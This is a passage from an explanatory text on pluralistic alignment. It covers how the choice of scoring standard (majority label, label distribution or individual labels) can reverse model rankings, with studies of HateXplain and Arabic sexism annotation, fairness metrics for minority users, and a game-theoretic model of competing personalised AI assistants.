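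Personalisation fits only the steerable form, where Sorensen and colleagues place customisation. An assistant that gives Dev only the advice he prefers leaves out other reasonable answers. It also can't match the population's frequencies, because he would then hear an answer 40% of the time because 40% of people prefer it. A developer could recover the population's distribution by combining predictions for many people, as the teams in the 2025 competition did, but would need annotators who represent that population.

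*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that each form needs its own kind of evidence. Evidence that a model is steerable must show that its output changes to match the particular user, not just that it differs between users. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by swapping in another user's reward.

Overton pluralism also needs a way to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if people can verify it conclusively or if an overwhelming majority from various backgrounds would agree with it. The second condition would count a nearly universal mistake as correct. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees. The false salary claim could qualify as reasonable because three of five people support it, unless someone checks the evidence first. Sorensen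 and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn Overton window can create false balance, and suggest indicating in replies how much support each answer has.

### The same predictions with opposite rankings

The choice of standard can reverse the result of a test. In the table below, 1 means toxic and 0 means not toxic, and each set of three numbers gives the answers for Ana, Ben and Dev in that order. One model always predicts the majority label, and the other predicts each person's label separately.

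| Comment | Actual labels | Majority label | Majority model | Personalised model | Vote of the personalised predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly swearing | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Sarcasm about the weather | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| An insult to a politician | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A crude joke | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

The personalised model makes two mistakes in twelve predictions, about Ben's view of the sarcasm and Dev's view of the insult. Each mistake reverses a two-to-one vote. The majority model gets every majority label right but is wrong for one person on every comment. Suppose also that a forum has a rule against insulting people, so that only the third comment breaks it. The scores are then:

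| What counts as correct | Majority model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| The forum's rule | 75% | 25% |
| The majority's label | 100% | 50% |
| The share who said "toxic" (average error, lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Each person's own label | 67% | 83% |

The majority model scores much better when judged against the rule or the majority label, while the personalised model scores better on individual labels and on the distribution of labels. If a developer swapped the predictions for Ana and Dev, the error in the predicted shares would still be 0.17, but accuracy on individual labels would fall from 83% to 50%. A good distribution score therefore doesn't show that a model matches each view to the right person.

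Reversals like this also happen in practice. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in which the team that ranked first against majority labels ranked only 14th to 16th when the organisers scored entries against the distribution of labels. Even so, Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that most perspectivist papers test their models against combined labels.

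A model trained on majority labels can score higher than a personalised one even when both are scored against individual labels. Ignatev and colleagues note that this can happen where most annotators agree, say seven out of ten, because the majority-label model has a much simpler problem to learn. If it predicts the majority label for such a comment, it is wrong for three people, but a personalised model with too little data may be wrong for more.

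### Disputed posts in English and Arabic

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test data, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Annotators also highlighted the words that explained their label. In 58% of pairs where one person chose "hateful" and the other "offensive", the words they both highlighted made up more than half of all the words either had highlighted. This suggests that they had read the post carefully and disagreed about where offensive becomes hateful, although with three people per post the researchers couldn't rule out mistakes.

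Researchers trained three versions of BERT: one on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate head for each of 106 annotators. All three matched the majority label on 80% to 83% of the posts that annotators agreed on, but on only 55% to 58% of disputed posts. The version with separate heads did worst on the disputed posts.

The researchers also report that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority and about 30% matched a minority annotator. The 70% doesn't fit the accuracy of 55% to 58%, so it probably includes predictions that matched nobody's label. Even if the 70% were accurate, it wouldn't show that a model had ignored minority annotators, because on a post that divides three annotators two to one, a model that predicted every label correctly would match the majority in 67% of its predictions.

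The study also does not test how well the heads predict individuals. For each post, Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the probabilities from all 106 heads to get one answer, although nearly all the heads belonged to people who had not labelled that post. They acknowledge that this can hide minority views that individual heads have learned. Even if Dev's head had predicted his label correctly every time, the average would not show it. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about averaging personal predictions, but not about making them.

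One recommendation is to replace the line between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm. A scale would record how much two people disagree, but it wouldn't make them agree. Raters still disagreed when Kumar and colleagues collected toxicity ratings on a five-point scale.

Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment as sexist or not. The three disagreed on 34% of the comments, and the share that an annotator called sexist ranged from 32% to 55%. The annotators did not seem careless, since each was right on at least 95% of hidden control items.

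On the combined test set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 against the majority labels and AraBERT, a small Arabic encoder, scored 0.77, but the two models tended to make opposite kinds of mistake. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were harmless comments that it labelled sexist, often religious advice about modest dress. The encoders more often missed sexism that was implied or presented as a woman's proper role. If a forum used these models for moderation, GPT-5.6 Terra would delete religious advice, while AraBERT would leave sexist comments up.

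Training on soft labels hardly changed the encoders' scores against the majority label. It brought their predictions closer to the annotators' split on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. The models had mostly become less certain on all comments, and none could reliably predict which comments annotators would dispute.

This study tested individual prediction by giving the language models eight of an annotator's own labels in the prompt. Compared with eight general examples, this lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate on individual labels for the Saudi and Egyptian annotators. It raised the rate from 20.6% to 23.7% for the Moroccans, even though they differed most in how often they called comments sexist. Eight labels are very few, so the result is weak evidence of what a longer history would achieve.

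### Users whom an average hides

Even when each person's own label is the standard, an average can hide losses for some users. Suppose a shared model is right 80% of the time for 85 users and 60% of the time for 15 users with unusual views. A personalised model raises accuracy to 83% for the larger group but lowers it to 50% for the smaller one. Average accuracy rises from 77% to 78%, but the users who most needed a personal model do much worse. In Mokhberian and colleagues' tests on offensive tweets, models with separate heads for each annotator beat models trained on majority labels when scored over all labels together, but not when scores were averaged across annotators.

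Jiang, Ustun and Hullman, in *Learning from Personal Preferences*, propose personalised error metrics, which require a model to work well across a varied population of users. They train an ensemble in which each model specialises in one segment of that population. A developer can apply the same idea to any personalised system by calculating each user's error rate and reporting the worst rates and the share of users who did better with the shared model.

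Researchers also need to decide who counts as a minority. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) counts users as a minority if the majority vote predicts their choices less than half the time. *PAFO* (2026), which deals with fairness in per-user reward models, measures how often other users share a person's preferences and counts the 15% with the least support as the minority. The second definition always produces a minority, even among people who nearly agree. The first can leave out people whom the shared filter often fails, such as Dev if he disagrees with the majority on 40% of comments.

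Some users have nothing to gain from personalisation. *When Personalization Meets Reality* points out that the possible gain depends on how well a shared model already does and how consistent the user is. Greta, who answers at random, would have a high error rate under any filter, so a developer who tried to help the user with the highest error rate could spend all their effort on her.

### Competition between personalised assistants

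So far a developer has chosen the standard. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether users could get what they want from a market of assistants even if no provider shares their aims. In their model, each provider first commits to how its assistant will behave. Each user then picks the assistant that leads to the best decisions by that user's own standard. Providers care about what users decide, as a drug company would if it offered an assistant to doctors.

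This example, based on one of their proofs, shows why personalisation matters. Ana and Dev are considering the same ten jobs, only one of which is good. Each gains 0.8 by choosing the good job, 0.1 by staying put and nothing by choosing any of the other nine. A random guess gains 0.08 on average, so without advice they stay put. Two providers know which job is good. Provider A earns 1/3 if Ana chooses the good job and 2/3 if Dev stays put. Provider B earns 1/3 if Dev chooses the good job and 2/3 if Ana stays put.

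If each assistant must treat everyone alike, both providers stay silent. Each earns 2/3, because the user they want to hold back stays put. If Provider A revealed the answer, Ana and Dev would both use it, and Provider A would earn only 1/3. Ana and Dev get 0.1 each.

With personalised assistants, Provider A can tell Ana the answer without telling Dev, which would raise its earnings from 2/3 to 1. But Provider B has the same reason to tell Dev. This competition leaves the users better off, since both learn the answer and get 0.8, and the providers worse off, since each ends up with 1/3.

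The general result depends on a condition called Weak Market Alignment. Each provider's interests must be a sum of separate parts, one for each user. Each user's interests must also be roughly a mixture of the providers' interests in that user's decisions:

u(a, y) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ Fⱼ(a, y) + c, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Here u is what the user gains from action a when the facts are y, Fⱼ is how much provider j likes that action, and c is a constant. The providers' biases must roughly balance, but no single provider has to want what Ana wants. If the condition holds exactly, then in every equilibrium of the personalised market, every user does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant that knows only what all the providers know.

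The proof assumes that Ana is doing worse than this. Any provider could then win her over by offering the assistant that is best for her. If none of them wants to, her decisions after the switch must not serve any provider's interests better than before. Ana's interests are a mixture of theirs with no negative weights, so the switch couldn't benefit her either, which contradicts the assumption.

Collina and colleagues checked the condition on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixtures of the models' answers approximated each group's answers well, and adding models improved the fit, though some groups were harder to match. But these models weren't competing, and a group's average answers are easier to match than one person's.

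The most demanding assumptions are about users, who must know how each assistant behaves, choose the best one and use it perfectly. They also judge an assistant by how well their decisions turn out, not by how much it agrees with them.

The model also leaves out harm to other people, because each user's gain depends only on that user's own action and the facts. A provider could serve Hugo perfectly by this standard while showing him every anti-immigrant insult that he didn't mind. The immigrants would have no say in the result, even if their own assistants served them just as well.
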